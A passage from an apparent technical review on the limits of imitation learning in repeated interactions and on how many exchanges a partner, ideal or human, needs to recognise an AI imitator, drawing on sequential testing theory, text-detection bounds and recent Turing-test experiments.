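Compounding disappears from this result because Foster and colleagues compare complete episodes rather than single steps. Suppose an expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If a copy would agree with the expert at every step of an episode, the copy acting alone would produce the same episode. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the copy is acting. Cloning keeps that chance small, and the copy doesn't have to do well in situations it could reach only by making a mistake.

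For such an expert, the total loss grows at most in proportion to T. People are less predictable, and for experts who choose at random, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed to hold the total loss constant must in general grow with T². Keeping the total loss the same over ten times as many rounds requires a distance about ten times smaller. The distance in their bound falls only with the square root of K, so this takes about a hundred times as many episodes. A builder who cares about the average loss per round doesn't need the extra episodes, because the average depends only on the distance.

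Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by cloning trained agents in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, BeamRider. Longer episodes did not make the clones worse relative to the agents they copied, and in BeamRider the clones did slightly better. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. None of these tasks involves a partner who adapts.

### A partner multiplies the situations

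In a repeated game where each player has N actions, a round has N² possible outcomes, so there are N^(2t) possible histories of length t. The surgeons have 59,049 possible histories after five operations and about 3.5 billion after ten. If they respond to everything that has happened, each history is a separate situation, and S, the number of situations in Rajaraman and colleagues' bound, grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

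Bandyopadhyay and colleagues analyse an imitation policy that takes this literally. When the current history occurs in the records, the AI chooses each action as often as people did after that same history. When it doesn't, the AI picks an action uniformly at random. If the AI imitates for T̃ rounds after learning from K episodes, their Lemma 5.2 states that

distance ≤ min{1, N^(2(T̃+1)) · T̃ · log K / K}

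The distance is the total variation distance between the distribution of histories that two members of the population produce together and the distribution that the AI and a member produce. There are at most N^(2(T̃+1)) histories of up to T̃ rounds.

Loftin and colleagues explain in the 2024 version of the paper that they treat every history as a situation and apply Rajaraman and colleagues' bound on lost reward, which holds for any choice of rewards. Lost reward can be turned into a distance by choosing any event, such as "both surgeons work fast in the last round", and giving a reward of 1 at the end if it happens. The difference in expected reward is then the difference between the probabilities of the event, and the total variation distance is the largest such difference.

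The 2024 bound was weaker. It had T̃² instead of T̃, an extra factor for the number of private types, and an upper limit of T̃ instead of 1, although a total variation distance can never exceed 1. The smaller power of T̃ makes sense because the reward in this argument is at most 1 for the whole episode, not 1 per round. The factor for types is gone because the published policy averages over the types of the people it copies, so the AI doesn't need to know which type it is playing.

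The table shows where the published bound falls to 0.1 when each player has two actions, using natural logarithms.

| Rounds of imitation (T̃) | Histories of that length | Episodes at which the bound reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 16 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 87,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.1 million |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9.6 billion |

With the surgeons' three paces, five rounds take about 530 million episodes and ten rounds about 100 trillion. Under the 2024 bound, five rounds with two actions would have taken 17 million episodes or more, depending on the number of types.

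According to the bound, these amounts of data are enough, but nobody has shown that an imitator needs that much. With 100,000 episodes of five rounds, for instance, the formula gives more than 1, so we can't tell from the lemma whether the imitation would be poor or excellent. The figures are also rougher than they look, because Rajaraman and colleagues state their bounds only up to a constant factor, which the lemma leaves out. The growth from row to row is more reliable than any single entry.

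The lemma also concerns an average over all the sets of records the AI might have received, not the copy it learns from one set. Suppose surgeons open with a fast operation 70% of the time. In 100 records, the share of fast openings will typically be four or five percentage points too high or too low. These errors cancel when averaged over many possible sets of records, and the lemma counts only the error that remains. But a hospital has only one archive, so its AI would repeat the same error with every colleague. The result of Foster and colleagues does cover the individual copy, which is one reason its distance shrinks more slowly as records accumulate.

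### Whether learning really takes billions of episodes

The policy in the lemma chooses at random whenever a history differs from the recorded ones in a single early operation. No neural network behaves this way, because networks respond to similar histories in similar ways. The Hanabi clones from the previous section learned from about 100,000 games. A two-player game has about 65 moves, so even two options per move would allow 37 quintillion possible games, and almost every position after the opening is new to the clones. Generalisation still let them average about 19 points when paired with themselves, but they also scored no points in many games, so it had not removed the problem.

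How much a network can generalise depends on how regular the population's conventions are. Suppose two surgeons can each work fast or cautiously, and they react only to how often each of them has worked fast. After ten operations there are 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of counts, but more than a million possible histories. A policy that uses only the counts could learn this convention from a modest archive. But if the surgeons also react to the order, as they do in the handshake, where one of them begins cautiously and speeds up later, no such policy can match them, however many records it learns from. This violates the main assumption of Foster and colleagues, that one of the candidate policies behaves as the surgeons do.

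Their formula also applies to a learner that rules nothing out. Suppose the history fully determines each surgeon's choice, and the learner considers every possible rule of this kind for two actions. To be 95% sure of a distance of at most 0.1, it needs about 48,000 episodes for five rounds and 48 million for ten. Both numbers are far smaller than those from the lemma, though they apply to a simpler population. The requirement still grows exponentially, about a thousandfold from five rounds to ten, because longer interactions allow so many more candidate policies.

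The two results are therefore compatible. Loftin and colleagues write that the data needed for imitation grows exponentially with the length of the game, which is true when the learner must be ready for any convention. A population could, for example, recognise its members by a secret code in which knowing the right reply to one sequence of actions doesn't help predict the right reply to another. Human conventions are probably more regular than that. A newly qualified surgeon learns to fit in after hundreds or thousands of operations rather than billions, although they also bring a lifetime of experience with people. The risk of an exponential need for data has therefore been proven for arbitrary conventions, but not for those of a real hospital.

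The length of the records matters as well as their number, because all these bounds assume that each recorded episode lasts at least as long as the imitation. Çelikok and colleagues argue that developers train conversational assistants mostly on fairly short interactions, and that the models can fail to generalise to long ones, such as those in which a user has corrected the same mistake several times. A network trained only on short histories has to extrapolate to longer ones, and the bounds don't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

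One such failure in language models is often called *persona drift*, the gradual loss of an assigned character or manner over a long conversation. Alice's hypothetical office assistant has a similar problem. It writes terse updates even after she has spent weeks teaching it to show empathy and give constructive feedback. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that a model like this may be unable to reproduce human behaviour over long conversations. We can't tell from an invented case how often this happens or after how many exchanges. Compounding error is one possible cause, but the model might also be giving too little weight to instructions from weeks ago.

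### What the person knew and the AI does not

Some errors remain even with unlimited records of the right length. People often act on information that the records leave out, such as a remark in the corridor or a colleague's reputation. An AI that learns from those records can treat its own guesses as facts.

Suppose the surgeons in the records knew each colleague's reputation. They worked fast 90% of the time with experienced colleagues and cautiously 90% of the time with inexperienced ones. Half of all colleagues were experienced. The AI has these records but doesn't know the reputations. For simplicity, we ignore anything the colleague's own choices reveal.

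Suppose the AI works cautiously in the first operation, which it does with probability 0.5, like the average surgeon. In the records, a cautious start was good evidence that the colleague was inexperienced, because the surgeon had chosen caution for that reason. After one cautious operation, the surgeon worked cautiously in the next 82% of the time, and after two, 89% of the time. A perfect clone reproduces these percentages, so it treats its first choice as evidence about the colleague, even though it made that choice at random. As a result, it settles into the wrong way of working half the time. Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in 2021 for sequence models, which predict the next item from the preceding ones and can treat their own past actions as evidence about the world.

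More records of the same kind would only give the AI a more precise estimate of the 82%. The mistake is also hard to find by inspecting the AI's choices alone, because its runs of fast and cautious operations are exactly as common as the surgeons'. The runs happen with the wrong colleagues, which a colleague would notice but an observer who knew nothing about that colleague would not.

An AI is right to draw on its own past actions when they concern the character it is playing. If it happened to start out acting like an experienced surgeon, it should continue to do so, because otherwise no single surgeon would produce its history. In the model of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, a member's only hidden information is their private type, so the policy in their lemma can safely average over it. Averaging stops being safe when the people in the records also had hidden information about their partner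 or the patient.

Designers can reduce the problem by recording what people knew or by giving the AI access to the same information. Where they can't do either, the AI has to learn by acting. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot match the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot cannot perceive everything a person can. Such a learner must make some mistakes. The researchers conclude that it has to interact with its environment, because demonstrations do not show the consequences of mistakes the expert never made. For an AI surgeon, that would mean finding out how colleagues respond when it misjudges them.

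### When the partner reacts to small oddities

An error by the AI can create an unfamiliar history, which leads it to make further errors. The partner's reactions can make the history even more unfamiliar. In Alice's office, the assistant's unfair assignments led colleagues to stop mentioning their personal constraints. Çelikok and colleagues emphasize that a small departure from what people expect of a human assistant can cause a large change in how those people behave, and the records may contain no example of the new behavior.

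The assistant then faces a history that is both new to it and misleading. In its records, an employee who mentioned no constraints usually had none, so a good imitation of a human assistant would give that employee more work. A person who had caused the silence might work out the reason and ask, but the assistant has no examples of this to imitate. Its next assignments are likely to be worse, which would give its colleagues even less reason to confide in it.

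Lemma 5.2 covers part of this process. Its distance refers to histories that the AI produces with a real member of the population, including that member's reactions to the AI's slips, which are rare if the slips are rare. But the lemma assumes that the member follows the same strategy as with a human colleague who had made the same choices. Alice's colleagues know that the AI is a machine. They may forgive its mistakes less readily than a person's, or tell it less from the first day, before it has made any. The histories would then differ from those in the records even if the AI imitated a person perfectly, and collecting more records of people working with each other would not reduce the difference.

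## How many exchanges a partner needs to recognise an imitator

A partner sees only the AI's actions, not its probabilities, and people's actions vary too. A colleague who works fast when the partner expected caution may be an imitator making an error or a surgeon having an unusual day. The partner has to weigh whether the actions come from a member of the population or from an imitator. Statisticians can calculate how long this takes for an ideal observer, who knows exactly how a person and the imitator would each behave, but real partners take longer.

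### Adding up the evidence

The observer tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the imitator would have produced the actions seen so far, divided by the probability that a person would have. Suppose people cooperate in 80% of rounds and the imitator in 90%, whatever happened earlier. Each cooperative round multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each defection multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so one defection cancels about six cooperative rounds. An observer who initially thinks a person and the imitator are equally likely is 95% sure of facing the imitator when the ratio reaches 19.

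Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so each round contributes an amount of evidence. The average contribution when the observer faces the imitator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier as a penalty for unhuman play. With q for the imitator's probabilities and p for a person's, it is

D(q ‖ p) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 per round

If the observer is facing a person, the logarithm falls instead, by D(p ‖ q) ≈ 0.044 per round on average. But a single defection moves the logarithm by 0.69, about nineteen times the average gain, so the ratio rises and falls for a long time before the trend becomes clear.

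### Wald's test and its expected length

In 1945, Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, a rule for deciding when to stop observing. After every round, the observer updates the ratio between the probability of the other player's moves if that player is an imitator and their probability if the player is a person. The observer concludes that the other player is an imitator if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, or a person if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise plays another round. For a 5% risk of error either way, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer rounds on average. Statisticians have since used the test to monitor surgeons and other doctors for unusual results.

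The average length follows from the evidence per round. When the test stops, the logarithm of the ratio is close to either ln 19 = 2.94 or −2.94. If the AI is the imitator, the test ends at the upper threshold 95% of the time, so the average final value is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. Wald showed that this average equals the expected number of rounds times the average evidence per round. The expected number of rounds is therefore 2.65/0.0367, or about 72. In general,

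expected rounds ≈ [(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / D(q ‖ p)

where α is the risk of taking a person for an imitator and β the risk of taking an imitator for a person. The formula slightly understates the length, because the last round usually carries the ratio a little past the threshold. An observer who had to choose the number of rounds in advance would need roughly 130 for the same reliability.

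| How often the imitator cooperates (people: 80%) | Evidence per round, D(q ‖ p) | Average rounds if the AI is the imitator | Average rounds if the partner is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0367 | 72 | 60 |
| 85% | 0.0084 | 316 | 293 |
| 82.5% | 0.0020 | 1,310 | 1,270 |
| 81% | 0.0003 | 8,370 | 8,260 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed, because each round then provides about a quarter as much evidence. For a small gap d, the divergence per round is close to d²/(2p(1 − p)), where p here is the rate at which people cooperate. The number of rounds varies widely around the average. Against the 90% imitator, the test can end after 25 rounds if all of them are cooperative, but it can also run well past 100.

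The same approximation links detection time to the amount of data the imitator learned from. An AI that estimates people's rate of cooperation from K recorded rounds will typically be off by about √(0.16/K), which is 4 percentage points for 100 rounds. With an error of that size, the formula gives about 5.3 × K rounds, so in this simplest case an imitator goes undetected for about five times as many rounds as it learned from. If it must learn a separate rate for each of nine equally common situations, it has a ninth of the records for each and goes undetected for a ninth as long. Populations that react to long histories create far more situations, which is why the errors described in the previous section matter so much for detection.

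Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, applied Wald's test to language models to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that passes for a human expert. They measure an imitation by the average number of samples a judge needs to recognise it. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would be hard to recognise in any single game, because most games end sooner. A builder can likewise compare the expected detection time with the planned length of the interaction.

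Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, infers from this work that halving the divergence per token (a word or word fragment) doubles the time a model goes undetected. This agrees with the quadrupling in the table, because halving the gap in probabilities cuts the divergence to a quarter.

Words in a text depend on earlier words, as surgeons' choices depend on earlier operations. The observer can still multiply ratios, using at each step the probabilities given everything so far, but the evidence may not arrive at a steady rate. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that it does over long texts, by treating language as a source whose statistical patterns stay the same throughout, though they acknowledge that real language is not like this. The assumption would be badly wrong for surgeons with a handshake. If members of the population never answer a cautious opening with a fast operation,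 one such operation shows that the surgeon is not a member, while hundreds of routine operations afterwards might add almost no evidence.

### When recognition is certain in the end

With a fixed gap, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so an ideal observer who keeps watching becomes as sure as they like. An imitator whose gap shrinks as the game goes on might escape this. For independent rounds, Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1948 gives the exact condition. Let p_t and q_t be the probabilities with which a person and the imitator choose their actions in round t, and suppose that each of them could take any action the other could. The observer then becomes certain in the limit if the sum

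Σ_t Σ_a (√p_t(a) − √q_t(a))²

grows without bound over the rounds t, where a runs over the possible actions. If the sum stays finite, the observer never becomes certain, however long they watch. Each term is the squared Hellinger distance from the previous section, applied to a single round. The theorem leaves no middle ground: the total variation distance between infinite histories is 1 in the first case, and in the second no event is certain under one source and impossible under the other.

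For the imitator that cooperates 90% of the time, every round adds about 0.02 to the sum, so it grows without limit. The same is true of any fixed error, however small. If the gap instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, from 10 percentage points in the first round to 5 in the second and 3.3 in the third, the sum converges to about 0.031. The total variation distance between complete histories is at most the square root of this, 0.18, so even someone who watched forever could guess correctly at most 59% of the time.

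A gap that shrinks like 1/√t is just large enough to make detection certain in the limit, because the squares of the gaps shrink like 1/t and their sum grows without bound. But the sum grows so slowly that the evidence that takes 72 rounds to collect against the fixed 90% imitator would take on the order of 10³⁶ rounds to collect here. Eventual certainty can therefore be irrelevant to a real partnership, and a builder learns more from the expected detection time than from Kakutani's condition.

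The gap between an imitator and the people it imitates can shrink steadily only if the imitator gets new information about what people would do. If it has stopped learning, nothing pushes its errors towards zero as the game goes on, and longer histories usually make them larger.

### An imitator that keeps receiving demonstrations

An AI that can keep asking people what they would do is the strongest case against the claim that imitation must fail. DAgger, described in the previous section, already asks an expert about situations the learner has created.

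DAgger's guarantees apply to tasks that restart. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) compares this to giving a driver a new car after every crash. But a surgeon who has lost a colleague's trust cannot start the relationship again. The paper's imitator is therefore designed for a single interaction that never restarts, even for training.

Their imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the person it copies, the *demonstrator*, and gives more weight to models that have predicted the demonstrator's choices well. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the best-supported models gives it. When those models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model gives the surgeon a 0.7 probability of working fast and 0.3 of working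 cautiously, while another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator works fast with probability 0.5, works cautiously with probability 0.3, and hands the decision to a human surgeon with probability 0.2. The surgeon's choice then becomes a new demonstration.

As the worse models lose weight, the remaining ones agree more often and the imitator asks less. Cohen and colleagues proved that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an infinite interaction, the expected total is finite. The imitator's requests therefore become rarer, though they may never stop.

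A simulated travel agency illustrates this. An imitator takes over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients. Each client runs a likelihood-ratio test much like the one above, and quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of its recommendations. The proven limit is far looser. If the roughly half a million candidate models all start out equally likely, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to give a practical estimate of how much help an imitator will need.

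The guarantees rest on two main assumptions. First, one of the candidate models must match the demonstrator exactly, and the imitator must be cautious enough to keep that model under consideration. Second, the surroundings must be *fair*, meaning that an action has the same consequences whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Under these assumptions, and with high probability, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. The total divergence between the histories that each would produce over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3). If the error were fixed, eight times as many rounds would give eight times as much evidence, but this limit rises only fourfold, so the average evidence per round shrinks towards zero.

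This does not prove that the imitator can go undetected forever, since a total that grows like t^(2/3) has no upper limit. The convergence result leaves the same gap, because it shows that the cubes of the imitator's errors have a finite sum, while Kakutani's condition concerns their squares. If the errors shrink like 1/√t, their cubes have a finite sum but their squares do not, so detection is still certain in the limit, though possibly after an extremely large number of rounds. Cohen and colleagues also proved that an event that is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remains unlikely when the imitator does. If surgeons almost never provoke a colleague into abandoning the convention, this result gives some protection against the imitator provoking one.

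A hospital would have trouble meeting the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues concede that no computer model will match a real person exactly, and a small permanent mismatch could again make the evidence of imitation grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The fairness assumption fails if the colleague treats the AI differently from a human, or notices when another surgeon takes over a decision. Someone also has to remain available to answer the AI's questions. The result still explains why the central claim covers only an AI that has stopped learning. Nobody has shown that an AI that can keep asking must be detected within any useful time.

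### What a real partner lacks

Unlike the ideal observer, who knows the exact probabilities for a person and for the imitator, a real partner has to estimate both from experience. Someone who has seen 100 rounds of human play knows the human rate of cooperation only to within about 4 percentage points, so a 5-point gap is hard to distinguish from estimation error.

People also differ in how often they cooperate. Suppose half the population cooperates 70% of the time and the other half 90%. An imitator that cooperates 90% of the time is indistinguishable from half the people it copies. An imitator that cooperates at the population's average of 80% matches nobody, and an ideal observer could expose it in on the order of a hundred rounds. A partner who knows only the average would suspect the first imitator and take the second for a person.

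Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes a similar point about programs that detect machine-written text. They have no single standard of human writing to compare with, because schoolchildren, lawyers and people writing in a second language all write differently. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Another research team built detectors for one standardised exam, reported near-perfect accuracy on that exam, and found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. Those detectors had the right baseline for their population. A surgeon's knowledge of the hospital helps in the same way, but it would mislead the surgeon just as much about a human newcomer from elsewhere.

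A partner's memory also affects detection. Someone who remembers only the last 20 rounds can never reach 95% confidence against the 90% imitator, because 20 cooperative rounds produce a ratio of only 10.5. Remembering everything can also slow detection if the imitation starts well and then deteriorates. After 50 rounds in which the AI behaves exactly like a person, the ratio has typically fallen to about 1/9. If the AI then starts cooperating 90% of the time, the partner needs about 140 further rounds to reach 19, compared with 80 from a fresh start. Quality-control engineers avoid this delay with CUSUM, a method E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It stops counting evidence that all is well once the score reaches a set floor, so a long good record cannot hide a recent change, as it can when a partner judges people by their whole track record.

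The observer must also do the calculation. Liu notes that this requires only ratios, and one can know that a friend uses a word twice as often as oneself without knowing how often either uses it. But the calculation depends on predicting text, which people do poorly. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) compared people with models directly and found that the models predicted better. If people cannot predict well what a person would write next, they will miss many small departures from it.

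Barnett and Besiroglu represent all this with a *slowdown factor*. A judge with a factor of 10 takes in a tenth of the evidence in each observation, and so needs ten times as many observations. They point out that a judge who notices only a tenth of the relevant details would be equally slow on average. Members of their research organisation, Epoch, pooled their guesses and estimated a 70% probability that the factor is between about 10 and 290.

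Liu tried to measure how much more slowly people gather evidence than an ideal judge would, using a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a bot. From the share of correct guesses, Liu estimated that players gained 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token, compared with 0.14 for an ideal judge, which implies that players were 5 to 14 times slower. The estimate is rough because Liu took the ideal figure from a general formula relating a model's accuracy to its training, applied it to GPT-4 alone, and compared it with results from a game that used several models. If people were slower by the same factor in the cooperation game, the average of 72 rounds would rise to between 360 and 1,000.

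A slowdown factor also assumes that people always move toward the right answer, only too slowly, an assumption Nuño Sempere singles out in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). It is questionable because people who take a quick reply or a polished tone as a sign of AI may become more confident in the wrong answer as they see more. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment that could test this, in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's performance on human text, because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a phrase that appears nowhere in the records. Liu suggests using two language models as the sources instead, since their probabilities are known.

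Finally, a partner needs a reason to test. In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator that cooperates 90% of the time treats its partner better than a person who cooperates 80% of the time, so the partner has little reason to investigate. The surgeons in the model of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues monitor their own lost payoff, which would not reveal this imitator. Partners may also start with little suspicion. If they think only one newcomer in a hundred is an imitator, they need a likelihood ratio of 1,881 to become 95% sure, which takes about 205 rounds on average. Schnell shows how judges who ignore this starting point make false accusations. If only one essay in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human ones will be wrong in 84% of its accusations.

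### The same limits in detecting machine-written text

Research on text detection has gone through a similar argument about whether imitation can succeed. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the best possible detector gets weaker as the total variation distance between human and machine text shrinks. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With TV for the total variation distance, their limit is

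AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The limit holds for any two sources. Sadasivan and colleagues mention the case of a model trained to write like a particular group of people, which is the textual equivalent of an imitation policy and its target population. They also found that, for a given pair of sources, a detector that mislabels less human writing as machine text must let more machine text through.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this conclusion was too pessimistic, because an observer can often collect more than one text. Their example is a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. A single post may reveal almost nothing, but the distance between human and bot collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The cooperation game shows both effects when, as before, people cooperate in 80% of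 rounds and the imitator in 90%.

| Rounds observed | Total variation distance | Best possible share of correct guesses | Upper limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 68% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 92% | 0.99 |

The third column uses a standard result, which Schnell explains, that the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2 when both sources are equally likely. Schnell also sees no contradiction between the two papers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the sources move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much an observer can learn from whatever difference remains.

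In practice, recognising an imitator depends on whether the partner can get more evidence. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, contrasts a chatbot, which one can prompt repeatedly, with a student's essay, where no second sample exists. A long partnership is like the chatbot case because every round gives the partner another observation. A single operation with a visiting surgeon is closer to the essay, and an imitator with modest errors could go undetected even if the colleague were an ideal observer.

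A partner has a further advantage over a program that reads finished text, because the partner can influence what the AI does next. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, where a questioner chooses each question based on the previous answers. For any fixed way of asking questions, the lowest possible error is still (1 − TV)/2, but the questioner can look for the questions that make TV largest. Being free to adapt can make the best possible test much better and never makes it worse.

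How much a partner gains by choosing actions to test the imitator depends on the imitator. In the worked example, the AI and the people it copies cooperate at the same rate whatever their partner does, so no choice of actions would expose the AI sooner. Among surgeons who respond to the whole history, a colleague could change pace unexpectedly and see how the AI reacts. This would lead to histories that are rare in the records, where a learned copy is likely to be least accurate. But the surgeon also risks confusing a genuine colleague, and may have to operate at the wrong pace for the patient.

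## How long people take to recognise an AI in practice

Wald's test gives a detection time for an observer who looks for an imitator from the first round and knows how a person would behave. In experiments, real people usually have a fixed time, from two minutes to a week, and give a verdict at the end. In most recent experiments, they had not recognised the AI by then. Nearly all of these experiments use language models that follow written instructions to seem human, so they are only indirect evidence about an AI like the surgeon.

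### How to measure recognition

Some people will call any partner an AI, so a study needs a comparison group whose partners are real people, and participants must not know which group they are in. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) examined group discussions with and without AI participants. In the groups without AI, 61% of participants believed an AI was present. If the researchers had questioned only groups with an AI, a figure of 61% would have looked like decent detection.

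A better measure is the share of AI partners that people call AI, minus the share of real people they call AI. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, collected both numbers in text chats with a single partner. They first ran a public online test of OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023), then a controlled experiment using five-minute chats (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024). A later version of the second paper added the newer GPT-4o. The table compares their results with those of two experiments from the first section.

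| Experiment | AI partners called AI | Real people called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt, 2023 | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4, 2024 | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| The later version, GPT-4o | 23% | 29% | −6 points |
| Yan and colleagues, undisclosed AI in a group task | 32% | 28% | 4 points |
| Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, GPT-5 in a figure-matching game | 41% | 16% | 25 points |

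The largest difference is in the figure-matching game, where partners depended on each other's descriptions. People may recognise an AI more readily when working with it than when making small talk, but the models and instructions also differed between these experiments, so the table isn't enough to tell whether they do.

Researchers can also have each participant chat with a person and an AI at once and ask which is the person. In this three-party test, participants who guess are right half the time, and a habit of calling everyone human (or everyone a machine) doesn't affect the result. Participants can compare the AI with an actual person, not just their idea of one. Surgeons can make a similar comparison because they operate with other colleagues in the same week.

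To learn when people recognise an AI, researchers have to ask them more than once or have them mark the moment. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), 20 participants each reviewed 40 pairs of dialogues and marked the utterance that revealed the artificial one. The marked position can be misleading. Participants spotted GPT-4's dialogues more often than those of another model, Mixtral, but marked a later utterance in them, probably because GPT-4 produced more utterances. The average moment of detection also leaves out everyone who never detected the AI. Researchers can more safely report the share of all partners who have recognised the AI by each round, keeping those who never do in the total.

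Asking people afterwards when they realised is less reliable. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), participants talked with an AI agent that had a face and a voice. The researchers then told them it was an AI and asked how long they had taken to realise. The answers ranged from under 10 seconds to over 5 minutes, or not at all. One person who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that unnatural mouth and face movements had given it away "from the very beginning".

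Asking participants whether their partner is an AI can change their later answers, because someone asked in the third round will look for signs of an AI in the fourth. Researchers can avoid this by asking each participant only once, and asking different participants at different times. They can also begin with open questions about the partner and see whether anyone mentions AI unprompted.

### Conversations of a few minutes

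The best-known three-party tests are in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human witness and an AI for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The median length of the 1,023 games was eight messages. The AI's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the person.

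GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when its instructions described a particular human character to play, and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56%. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which shows that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation.

GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person despite its 73% win rate, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations contained a difference, but people misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and an AI can fit the idea of a human better than a real person does.

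When they published the work as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen added a test of 15-minute games with 205 online workers. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the new test used GPT-5 instead, and we can't attribute the fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to the extra time.

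Llama and ELIZA allow a better comparison because they were in both the short and the long tests. Among online workers, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the short test to 56% in the long one, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Drops like these would be expected if more time helps interrogators, but either could easily be due to chance. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

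In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen (2026) tried to make the test harder for the AI by running it in Finnish, a language with less training data and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. Each of the 36 participants put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2. After every pair of answers, the participant judged which came from the person or stayed undecided. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

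The participants did no better than chance at any stage. When they chose an answer, they were right 49% of the time during the game and 52% at the end. They became more willing to choose, with undecided verdicts falling from 24% to 8%. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest ability to detect the AI. An hour of play also gave participants less evidence than its length suggests, because it included time spent waiting for and writing answers, and they asked only about five questions each.

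Other three-party tests have had different outcomes. Jones and Bergen cite experiments in which people identified older language models more than 90% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a more recent attempt whose result contradicted Jones and Bergen's, though it had methodological uncertainties of its own, and raises the question of whether the models would still pass without a time limit. The Finnish experiment had no time limit, but it included so few questions that it answers this only partly.

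### Whether longer conversations and better judges help

Tests of older models found that people recognised them more easily in longer conversations. In *X-TURING* (2024), even the best model, GPT-4, passed less often as dialogues grew longer, having passed 51.9% of the time after three turns. Later evidence is less consistent. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online group discussions from generated ones. The success rate rose up to a length of eight and then declined, but the effect of length was not significant.

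People may still sense a decline that they don't attribute to a machine. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated replies for qualities such as naturalness and keeping track of the context. Ratings of human-written replies rose slightly as the dialogue went on, while ratings of the model's replies fell. The theory of compounding errors would predict this, although the raters were judging quality and did not have to say who wrote each reply.

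The evidence on expertise is also mixed. Jones and Bergen found in their 2023 test that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games in the test, detected the models more often. In the three-party tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and letting people practise with feedback, to find out whether anyone can learn to tell the difference reliably.

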